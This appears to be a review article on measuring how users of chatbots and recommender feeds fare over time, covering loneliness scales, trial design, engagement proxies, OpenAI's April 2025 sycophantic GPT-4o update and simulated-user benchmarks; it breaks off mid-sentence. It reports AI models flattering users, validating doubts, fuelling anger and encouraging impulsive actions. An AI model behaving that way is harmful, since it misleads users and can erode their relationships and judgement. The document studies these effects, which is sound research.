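# Measuring how the users of deployed AI systems behave and fare over time

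## What is measured when users are studied instead of models

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and scoring its answers without involving any users. A smaller body of work follows users over weeks or months to measure how they behave and how they fare. These studies cover chatbots, which converse in natural language, and recommender systems, which select and rank items such as the posts in a social media feed. Most of their methods come from psychology, medicine and media research. Many people use these systems. *Tailored to you* (2026), a trial of personalised language models, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily.

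Two people might talk to a chatbot about feeling low, one mentioning it ten times in a single evening and the other once a week for ten weeks. Their transcripts may be similar in wording and length, but Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that the risk may differ. The single evening may reflect curiosity about the subject, while ten weeks of such remarks may point to a more serious pattern. That reading can be wrong in either direction, since a person in acute trouble might say everything in one night. The transcripts alone don't settle either case, so someone would have to find out how the two people were doing.

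### Model behaviour, user behaviour and user outcomes

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) ask researchers to distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: the model's behaviour, the user's behaviour, and the user's outcomes, such as changes in loneliness, skill, health or belief. An assistant's habit of endorsing whatever the user believes is model behaviour, more frequent requests for advice are a change in user behaviour, and lower satisfaction with human relationships is an outcome. Measuring one may help explain the others, but it cannot replace measuring them.

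One chatbot trial measured the model, its users' behaviour and their outcomes. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and affirm users whether or not the facts warrant it. For three weeks, 1,364 people in the United States either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. The researchers measured the model by checking that the chatbots' replies differed as intended. They also asked participants how much time they spent with other people (behaviour) and how satisfying they found those interactions (outcome). Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group reported slightly lower satisfaction but no significant difference in time spent with others, so measuring time alone would have missed the difference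 in satisfaction.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable study of a recommender feed. In 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. To record the system's behaviour, some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The researchers measured users' behaviour through survey answers about their use of X and lists of the accounts they followed. The outcomes included political attitudes and life satisfaction. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more with X and moved towards more conservative views on several current issues, while their wellbeing did not detectably change.

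Companies record a lot of data on engagement (time spent, clicks, return visits), but engagement doesn't directly measure how users fare. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, call it at best an indirect proxy for what users say they value. Engagement can also change when an outcome does not. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes a trial from the 2020 US election in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Time on the platforms fell substantially, but Gauthier and colleagues note that the researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or polarisation.

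### Four families of long-term risk

Mitchell and colleagues sort the possible harms of prolonged chatbot use into four groups. All of these effects appear or become more pronounced the longer people use a chatbot.

| Family | Effects | Why one session does not reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Human-like bonds with the system; emotional reliance that gets in the way of human relationships | Bonds strengthen as the system remembers past conversations, and social habits take time to shift |
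| Cognitive | Loss of skills that the user hands over to the system; misplaced trust in its answers | Skills fade through lack of practice, and trust drifts as use becomes a habit |
| Epistemic | Delusions that harden through affirmation; drift in opinions, goals and values; persuasion across many sessions | Small shifts add up, and a model that responds safely in a brief exchange may not do so after a long history |
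| Clinical | New or worsening mental health problems; compulsive use | Onset and escalation are visible only as a trajectory |

The families overlap, since someone who uses a chatbot compulsively may also see less of their friends. Some entries have stronger evidence than others. Mitchell and colleagues cite only one work for persuasion that happens in small amounts over many sessions, and elsewhere they group that work with studies of manipulation within a session, so this entry is closer to a hypothesis than a finding. Other entries have precedents in older technology. They cite research linking satellite navigation to a decline in specific skills, and they point to recommender systems that foster addictive use when their designers optimise for immediate engagement.

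Users may also benefit, and a study that measures only harms will miss this. Li and colleagues point out that people often seek advice in order to change their beliefs or actions, and that a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. They cite research on AI companions that found momentary reductions in loneliness after use over a week. A change in the user is therefore not enough to show harm, and researchers have to specify which changes would count as harmful or beneficial, and why.

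### How outcomes become numbers

Loneliness is a state of mind, so researchers usually measure it by asking people questions. *Measuring loneliness* (2018), guidance from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), defines it as an unwelcome feeling that arises when people's social relationships do not match those they want. Someone can be alone a great deal without being lonely. The guidance recommends the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, derived from a longer scale from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Respondents report how often they feel that they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others, choosing between "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often" for each. The questions leave out the word "lonely" because some people are reluctant to admit to loneliness. The ONS advises adding a direct question about loneliness at the end; in its tests,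 asking that question first produced different results.

Each answer scores 1, 2 or 3, so the total runs from 3 to 9. *Increased prevalence of loneliness and associated risk factors during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which used data from a Canadian study of ageing, counted people who scored 5 or more as lonely. Roughly a fifth of the sample met that cut-off, so most people scored 3 or 4. A person who starts at 3 cannot score any lower, however much a chatbot helps, so in a general sample the scale has more room to register harm than benefit. The ONS warns that the questions are unsuitable for diagnosing individuals.

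Researchers call a scale validated when they have checked how well it performs. *Research on the measurement of loneliness* (Alma Economics, 2025), a review for the UK government, distinguishes several such checks. Construct validity is the extent to which a scale measures the concept it is meant to measure. Test-retest reliability is the consistency of its results from one occasion to another, and responsiveness is its ability to detect a meaningful change. Responsiveness matters most for following users over time, but it has the least evidence behind it. The review covered 50 studies that tracked loneliness through a programme or activity. Three scales were used most often, including the three-item scale, but the literature offered no basis for judging which captures change best. A null result on a short scale may therefore mean either that loneliness did not change or that the scale was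 not sensitive enough to detect a change.

Other scales cover emotional dependence, mental effort, values, life satisfaction and a sense of purpose. Researchers must use a scale at least twice to measure change. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed people in three rounds and included the loneliness scale in the first and last, so each person's scores can be compared. It measured problematic AI use only in the last round, so it can show who had a problem by then, but not whether the problem had grown.

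Questions about past weeks also depend on memory. In experience sampling, researchers send short questionnaires once or several times a day, so that people report on the present. For seven days, participants in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* received eight prompts a day on their phones, at random moments within fixed blocks of time, and rated from 0 to 100 how lonely they had felt in the last hour. *Quality over Quantity*, a study of older people in Indiana, argues that such reports catch variation and context that retrospective surveys miss. The method is demanding, though, and only 272 of the 509 people the researchers interviewed took part in the week of sampling. A diary can tie reports to particular uses of AI. For two weeks, participants in *Generative Confidants* (2026) filled in a form within a few hours of conversations with generative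 AI about emotional support.

Behavioural records do not depend on memory. In the loneliness study with eight daily prompts, the phone app also logged calls, text messages and time in communication apps. Such records show exactly what a person did but not how they felt, since an hour on the phone may be comforting or spent arguing. Some researchers therefore have a model estimate a person's psychological state from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues consider these estimates weak approximations unless they are properly validated, and note that a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it.

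Researchers can measure skill and knowledge by setting a task and scoring the result. This avoids relying on people's opinions of their own competence, which may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, cite work in which people overestimated the benefits of AI on simple tasks. To test whether a skill has faded, researchers have to test people without the AI, because a good result with it may be due to the system.

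### Separating an effect from a coincidence

Suppose heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may turn to it more. There may also be confounding, where a third factor, such as a divorce, causes both the loneliness and the heavy use. Li and colleagues give the example of a four-week trial in which Cathy Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effects on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Because the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, this result does not establish that heavier use caused the worse outcomes.

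Randomisation assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A control group, which goes without the thing under study or gets an ordinary version of it, provides the comparison. Without one, researchers can mistake changes that would have happened over time anyway for effects of the thing under study. In *Tailored to you*, several measures changed from session to session in the same direction and by similar amounts in every group, so the differences between the groups' chatbots cannot explain those changes.

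Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. Attrition, the loss of participants before the end, can undo this if the people who leave differ from those who stay. In the X experiment, 22.7% of the people who had to switch feeds dropped out, against 20.9% of the rest, and Gauthier and colleagues ran further checks to show that the departures did not drive their results. Other participants stay but do not follow instructions. About 85% of those in the X experiment reported keeping to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% of those with the browser extension doing so. Excluding everyone else would spoil the comparison, because people who follow instructions may differ from people who do not. *Intention-to-treat analyses and missing outcome data* (2024) sets out the remedy, which is to analyse all participants in the group they were randomly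 assigned to, whatever they then did. This estimates the effect of the assignment, which is usually somewhat smaller than the effect of the use itself.

Studies with different scales need a common unit. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, name two ways of comparing groups on a numerical outcome: the plain difference between the averages, and the standardised difference. For the standardised version, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The sample in *Meaning in Life*, which answered the three loneliness questions in Spanish, had an average of 3.76 and a standard deviation of 1.20. Imagine a trial with the same spread, in which the control group ends at 3.76 and the chatbot group at 4.06:

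d = (4.06 − 3.76) / 1.20 = 0.25

A difference of 0.30 points in the average could arise if 30 people in every 100 moved up by one answer option on one question, or if 5 in every 100 went from the lowest possible score to the highest and nobody else changed. The second situation is far more alarming. For comparison, satisfaction scores in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues were 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (d = 0.20).

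### What each study design can show

A one-time survey can show which things go together, but not what causes what. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, found that people who used AI for company tended to be less lonely than those who didn't, but that among these users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it tended to be lonelier. In a panel survey, the same people answer the same questions repeatedly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes one by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. With data like these, researchers can see whether a change in use comes before a change in loneliness, and can control for lasting differences between people. But an event between two rounds, such as a bereavement,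 could still affect both AI use and loneliness.

Usage logs, the provider's records of what users and the system did, cover natural behaviour on a large scale. However, they seldom include outcomes for users, and AI companies hold most of the logs. Researchers can also use language models to simulate users and explore dangerous conversations without exposing real people to them, but these simulations cannot measure outcomes such as loneliness.

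Randomised trials give the best evidence of cause, but only for the effects of what the researchers randomised. Participants in *Tailored to you* came to feel closer to the model and disclosed more to it, but the trial cannot establish whether one change caused the other. Trials typically last weeks, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently. Personalisation adds a difficulty that drug trials do not have. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that a chatbot that adapts to its user is not a fixed treatment, and that after hundreds of exchanges two people in the same group may be talking to systems that work differently.

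The length of a study also affects its results. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, describe how the novelty wears off after the first session, while people learn how the tool works and find new uses for it or abandon it. An effect seen in the first two weeks may fade by the sixth month, and other effects may only begin then.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a product for a set time. This measures how stopping affects current users, which may not be the reverse of how starting affected them. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on shifted political attitudes, but switching it off did not shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on.

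## Why good answers today do not show good effects later

Rating the quality of one day's posts could not have predicted the lasting effects of X's feed algorithm. There are four reasons to think such ratings will often miss what happens to users of feeds or chatbots. Effects may build up over many sessions, first reactions may fade, people may change their habits and goals in response to the system, and a metric that once tracked users' welfare may stop tracking it when a company optimises for it. These reasons need different kinds of evidence, and some have much more of it than others.

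### Small effects may build up

Suppose each conversation with a chatbot increases a user's reliance on it by 0.01 standard deviations. A trial of a single conversation would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual significance threshold. If the increases add up, the reliance of someone who has one conversation a day will rise by a full standard deviation after 100 days, which is a very large change. But the increases may also wear off. If a tenth of the accumulated change disappears before each new conversation, the total levels off at 0.1 standard deviations. A test of one conversation therefore cannot show whether the long-term harm will be serious or negligible.

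The build-up can occur in the system as well as in the user. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which a long conversation history alone led a model to give delusional replies. For users, they note that clinical researchers model some mental disorders as sets of symptoms that reinforce one another. In such a loop, a person may change little for a long time and then get worse quickly. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for these turning points in repeated measurements of chatbot users. Nobody yet knows how often chatbot use contributes to such a loop.

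The three-week sycophancy trial partially tests this argument. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Participants still felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, and this feeling rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one, as the argument predicts. Another result fits the argument less well. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. But the difference appeared early and then persisted, so a one-week trial would probably have found much the same thing. Three weeks is a short time to look for effects that accumulate, and the trial does not show what would happen over a year.

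### First reactions fade

Because novelty wears off, a test in the first few days may overstate how much people will like a chatbot later. Someone who finds a blunt assistant unpleasant at first may also come to prefer it, so a short test can lead a company to reject a change its users would have welcomed after a month. This is one reason companies that run recommender systems also test changes over longer periods. Some trials have measured directly how people get used to a warm chatbot.

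The argument doesn't apply equally to every rating. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, only feeling understood rose over time among the measures taken after each conversation. Others, such as participants' mood and how certain they felt of their views, stayed flat or fell slightly. Early scores on these measures were a fair guide to later scores.

The sycophantic group consistently reported feeling better after its conversations than the neutral group did, yet it ended up less satisfied with its dealings with other people. The researchers attribute much of this to how participants compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by those people than by their chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points. By making participants feel understood, the chatbot may have made their other relationships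 seem worse. This explanation rests on statistical associations within the trial, because the researchers could randomise which chatbot participants used but not how understood they felt. If it is right, stable approval over many weeks would not be enough to show that users were doing well.

### People change how they use the system

Developers usually train and test a model as if its users' preferences were fixed. Mitchell and colleagues object that over months people take up new tasks, grow older and change their minds about what they want, sometimes because of the system itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes people using its chatbot, ChatGPT, for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A test set that matched users' questions in early 2024 would have contained too few of these conversations by 2025, however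 well the model answered the questions in it.

Users also learn to manage the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of someone who opens a music service while working and wants calm songs. The service's owner profits from longer listening. Suppose a lively opening song leads to ten songs on average and a calm one to four. An algorithm that maximises listening will keep choosing lively songs unless the listener rejects more than 60% of them, even if the listener accepts every calm one. Rejecting a lively song is then partly a tactic for getting calm ones. Someone reading the usage log would see that the listener often rejects lively songs, but could not tell whether the listener dislikes them or enjoys them too much to work.

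Critics can reasonably object that models do not stay around long enough for long-term studies of their users. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024 and had released five major updates to it by the following May. A year-long study of its users would have covered six versions, and people would have been using something else by the time the results appeared. A benchmark has the advantage that developers can rerun it on a new model the same day.

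One reply is to study behaviours that recur from model to model. Ibrahim and colleagues wrote instructions that made a model sycophantic, neutral or challenging while keeping its tone and formatting the same, so their results concern a way of responding that later models may share. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the AI company Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sycophancy was still the central problem with a GPT-4o update three years later, so a long trial of it that began in 2022 would have been useful in 2025.

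The other reply is to measure continuously, asking a changing sample of users the same questions as the product changes. A sudden shift in their answers after an update would give researchers a reason to examine that update. Neither reply fully removes the difficulty. Sycophancy may affect people differently when a chatbot remembers months of conversation than when it forgets each one, so old results need checking. Continuous measurement also has no control group, so something other than the update may have caused a sudden shift.

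### When a measure becomes a target

Companies rarely measure welfare directly. They use a proxy metric, such as ratings or return visits, which is easier to measure and usually tracks welfare. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Selection explains why. Suppose a company builds 50 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest ratings. Some versions get high ratings by helping people and others by flattering them. The more versions the company tries and the harder it pushes for ratings, the more likely it is to find one that scores well by flattery. Ratings can therefore mislead about the released version even if they were a fair guide across ordinary chatbots.

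A proxy may also be poor from the start. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) report 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems scored well on tests but had disappointing results in use. One is a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It performed well in its developer's validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The collection includes only failures, so it can show that this gap occurs in several fields but not how common it is.

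Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish a bad proxy from a measurement at the wrong time, and this is useful because the two problems need different remedies. They define a system's utility as a change in what a person is able to do:

utility = ability after using the system − ability before

An assistant's effect can be measured against the person's starting level or against what the person could do without help at the same later date. A programmer might solve 60% of a set of tasks before getting an AI assistant and, six months later, solve 80% with it and 50% without it. The assistant now adds 30 percentage points to what she can do unaided, but her unaided score has fallen 10 points from her starting level. Even with a good measure of programming, a company that made only the first comparison would not detect that decline.

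Users' satisfaction with an answer is a particularly tempting proxy for its later effects, because users can report it immediately. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) explains the problem with a medical example. Suppose the people whose preferences shape a chatbot mostly favour a healthy lifestyle over drugs. The chatbot will then tend to recommend diet and exercise over statins, which lower cholesterol, and these users will rate its advice highly. Their ratings don't change how likely each treatment is to work for a given patient. Whether the advice was good depends on that patient's health years after anyone has stopped collecting ratings of the conversation.

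### A model of users who would rather have stopped

A company that wants its users to be happy can still go wrong if it relies on their behaviour to judge what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of a feed. The platform in the model tries to maximise its users' welfare rather than profit, but it can observe only their behaviour, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. Each user, however, has two conflicting sets of preferences. The impulsive preferences lead the user on to the next item whenever the last one was gripping, even if the user hadn't meant to continue. The reflective preferences determine whether the user opens the app at all, and at some point they favour closing it.

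A simplified version of the arithmetic brings out the danger. Let p be the probability that impulse carries the user on after each item. The user then consumes 1/(1 − p) items on average, which is 2 items if p is 0.5 and 10 items if p is 0.9. Now suppose that an item in the first feed is worth +0.2 to the user, after subtracting the value of whatever else they could have done with the time, and that an item in the second feed is worth −0.1:

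first feed: 2 × 0.2 = +0.4

second feed: 10 × (−0.1) = −1.0

Engagement is five times as high in the second feed, but opening it leaves the user worse off. A company that looked only at session length would choose the second feed.

The full model explains where the worthless items come from. It has four quantities:

- p, which the researchers call "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self.
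- q, or "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants another.
- v is the average value of an item while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases. While the user is interested, they consume 1/(1 − q) items on average and gain v − W from each. Once their interest has run out, impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items, which give them nothing and cost them W each. Adding the phases together gives:

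session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee this, so if a visit would make the user worse off on average, they don't open the app, and both quantities are zero. The −1.0 in the simplified example therefore applies to someone who opens the feed anyway, perhaps because they misjudge how long they will stay. In the following table, W is 1 and v is 3.

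| Content | p | q | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | +4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | +3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | +1 |
| At the limit | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | +10 |

Two kinds of content in the table produce an average session of five items, but the user gains 1 from the very moreish kind and 10 from the kind that stays interesting for longer. A platform can't tell them apart by session length. If it kept making its content more moreish, sessions would triple from two items to six, and then the user would quit the platform altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey", and they prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit.

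They also prove, more generally, that when the content that maximises engagement is worse for users than the best content available, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. An example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. This second possibility involves no loss of self-control, and it has a counterpart in chatbots. An assistant that takes six exchanges to settle a question will receive more messages than one that settles it in a single reply.

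Engagement can still be a good guide to welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, because maximising one then comes close to maximising the other. A company therefore has to find out whether these conditions hold, and the model suggests several ways to do so. The company could ask users how much they had wanted to consume. People viewing the very moreish content would have wanted two items, on average, but consumed five, and from the excess of three the company could infer that p is 0.75. It could also count the people who stay away, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a warning sign. Or it could insert a pause and see how many people leave. Reducing regret should not become a target in its own right, though, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret but may be missing something they would value.

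These results describe an imagined user, and the numbers in the table are invented. The model also leaves out habit formation, although Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that habits may play a major role in overconsumption. It does not transfer directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's user has to write something before the next reply appears. In an extension of the model, an active choice interrupts the impulsive self, but previews of the next items can reactivate it. A chatbot that ends each reply by offering to do something more may work like a preview, but this analogy is untested.

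### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025 and started withdrawing it the following Monday. The company first published a brief account of what had happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, on 2 May, the longer explanation that also describes the growth in personal advice.

The trouble began partly in training. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes it more likely to write the kinds that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable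 replies.

The update then went through the company's usual checks before release. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. They were also good in a small A/B test, in which some users received the new version and the company compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of that process. Managers gave the evaluation and A/B test results more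 weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback without giving enough attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

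Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, add two details that the company's accounts leave out. Four employees said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version daily, so it did well on engagement as well as on ratings. The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. Users' complaints had exposed an abrupt change within three days, but the March version had been in use for about a month.

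The episode is good evidence that proxies can fail. The model did well on ratings and return visits, but the company soon judged it unacceptable. The company had used ratings both to train the model and to test it. The episode is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because the update was in general use for only a few days and neither account reports any measurement of how users were faring.

OpenAI promised to block releases over problems of behaviour and personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. Later releases reflect some of these promises. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the main model scores 0.052 on a sycophancy test, against 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common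 among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that emotional reliance would be part of standard safety testing for future models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests built on conversations in which typically no single message reveals a risk, and a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company decided on safety grounds not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

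These changes are substantial, and the later tests partly account for accumulation. But the tests still measure the model's behaviour, so a 69% fall in sycophantic replies does not show that its users fare better.

### Who decides what is good for a user

Many people like sycophantic chatbots. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let users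 choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

Judging chatbots by users' loneliness or skill instead of by their choices can be criticized as paternalistic, because adults are entitled to prefer comfort to good advice and researchers have no special authority over how other people should live. The same criticism applies to the theory of Kleinberg and colleagues. They treat what users prefer on reflection as users' real preferences, which is a moral assumption that no usage data could confirm.

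The best reply is to ask users, at a time when they are not using the product, what they want from it. They could say in advance how much time they want to spend on it and what they hope to get from it, then say months later whether it turned out as they wished. Researchers would then be judging the system by the users' own standards. A designer can also help people without making their choices for them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a system that recommends an outing only if the enjoyment is sufficiently likely to outweigh the cost of getting there. Another version recommends one only if the user is unlikely to regret passing up a better alternative. When no outing qualifies, the system can make no suggestion and leave people to choose for themselves. Uğurel and Yabe have so far tested this only on simulated travellers,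 partly because nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation.

Asking people still leaves hard choices to the researchers. They have to decide what probability counts as "sufficiently likely" and how to weigh a gain in confidence against a loss of skill. Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend reporting each effect separately for this reason, but a company deciding whether to release a model still has to weigh them. People's considered views can also conflict with what they do for years, and it isn't obvious that the considered view should always take precedence.

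If months of conversation with a chatbot have changed what a person values, they may sincerely approve of a result that they would have rejected at the start. Researchers can record both judgements, but they cannot determine by measurement which one should count.

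## Tests that stand in for users: impact benchmarks and simulated conversations

Studies of people are slow, so developers would like tests that predict how users will fare without involving real users. The main candidates are benchmarks and conversations with simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared both with the results of real people who asked chatbots for medical advice.

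Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each participant either to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, which was told to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge.

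| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 48% at most | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 48% figure is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots, and 48% is the highest rate consistent with that ratio.

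The models could identify the conditions, but their replies to participants included a relevant one in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only some of the necessary details. Participants also struggled to pick out the correct suggestions. About 34% of the conditions in the models' replies were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants listed at the end.

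Tests without real users would not have revealed these problems. The researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

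A second language model played the patient ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did, whereas real people varied much more. The simulated results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would respond to correctly, and did not predict at all in which scenarios people would name a relevant condition. These estimates are imprecise because each chatbot was tested on only ten scenarios. But the simulated patients named a relevant condition at least 26 percentage points more often than people did, a gap too large to be due to chance.

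The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, the stand-ins only had to predict the result of a single conversation, which is easier than predicting how someone will fare after a year of conversations.

### How researchers simulate a user

A simulation starts with a persona, such as a 19-year-old who has just moved to a new city, and a scenario, such as asking whether to skip a party. One language model then writes the user's messages, and the chatbot under test replies. To represent months of use, researchers can run a series of sessions and update the persona's circumstances between them. Finally, a fixed rule or another language model scores the transcripts.

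Simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators carry out the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The simulators tended to supply all their details at once and showed little realistic frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they often changed course quietly where a person would have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones.

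The researchers combined six measures of how closely simulators resemble people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators based on more capable models were not reliably more realistic, except among OpenAI's models, so general progress in AI may not make simulators realistic enough.

Mitchell and colleagues note that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that the scenarios become less realistic as the simulated period grows. Rare errors also accumulate. If a simulated user has a 2% chance per session of doing something the real person never would, the chance of at least one such error in 100 sessions is 87%. A single error, such as quitting a job, could change the rest of the simulation.

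Personas can also turn into stereotypes. A model asked to play a retired widow may draw on what its training data associates with widows, and so make her lonelier or worse with technology than most widows are. This would distort comparisons between groups of users, which are one of the main reasons for using personas.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that simulations cannot reveal risks that are absent from the simulator's training data. Before people grieved over the replacement of GPT-4o, for instance, a simulator might never have produced a user who did. Yet they also recommend simulation for studying harms that have not yet appeared in real use. Both points can hold if the new harm combines familiar behaviours, such as flattery and social withdrawal, but simulation is much less useful for harms that nobody has thought of.

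### ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) use simulated conversations to test AI systems for a wide range of behaviours that might help or harm users. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions, drew on theories of wellbeing to class possible effects as psychological, physical or social. They held a two-day workshop, invited experts and organisations to propose measures, and adapted existing benchmarks. A language model turned this material into specific behaviours to look for, and experts on the team revised the list. ImpactBench has 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. Of these, 460 concern desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to think for themselves, and 349 concern undesirable ones, such as excessive flattery.

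Each measure then goes through the same process:

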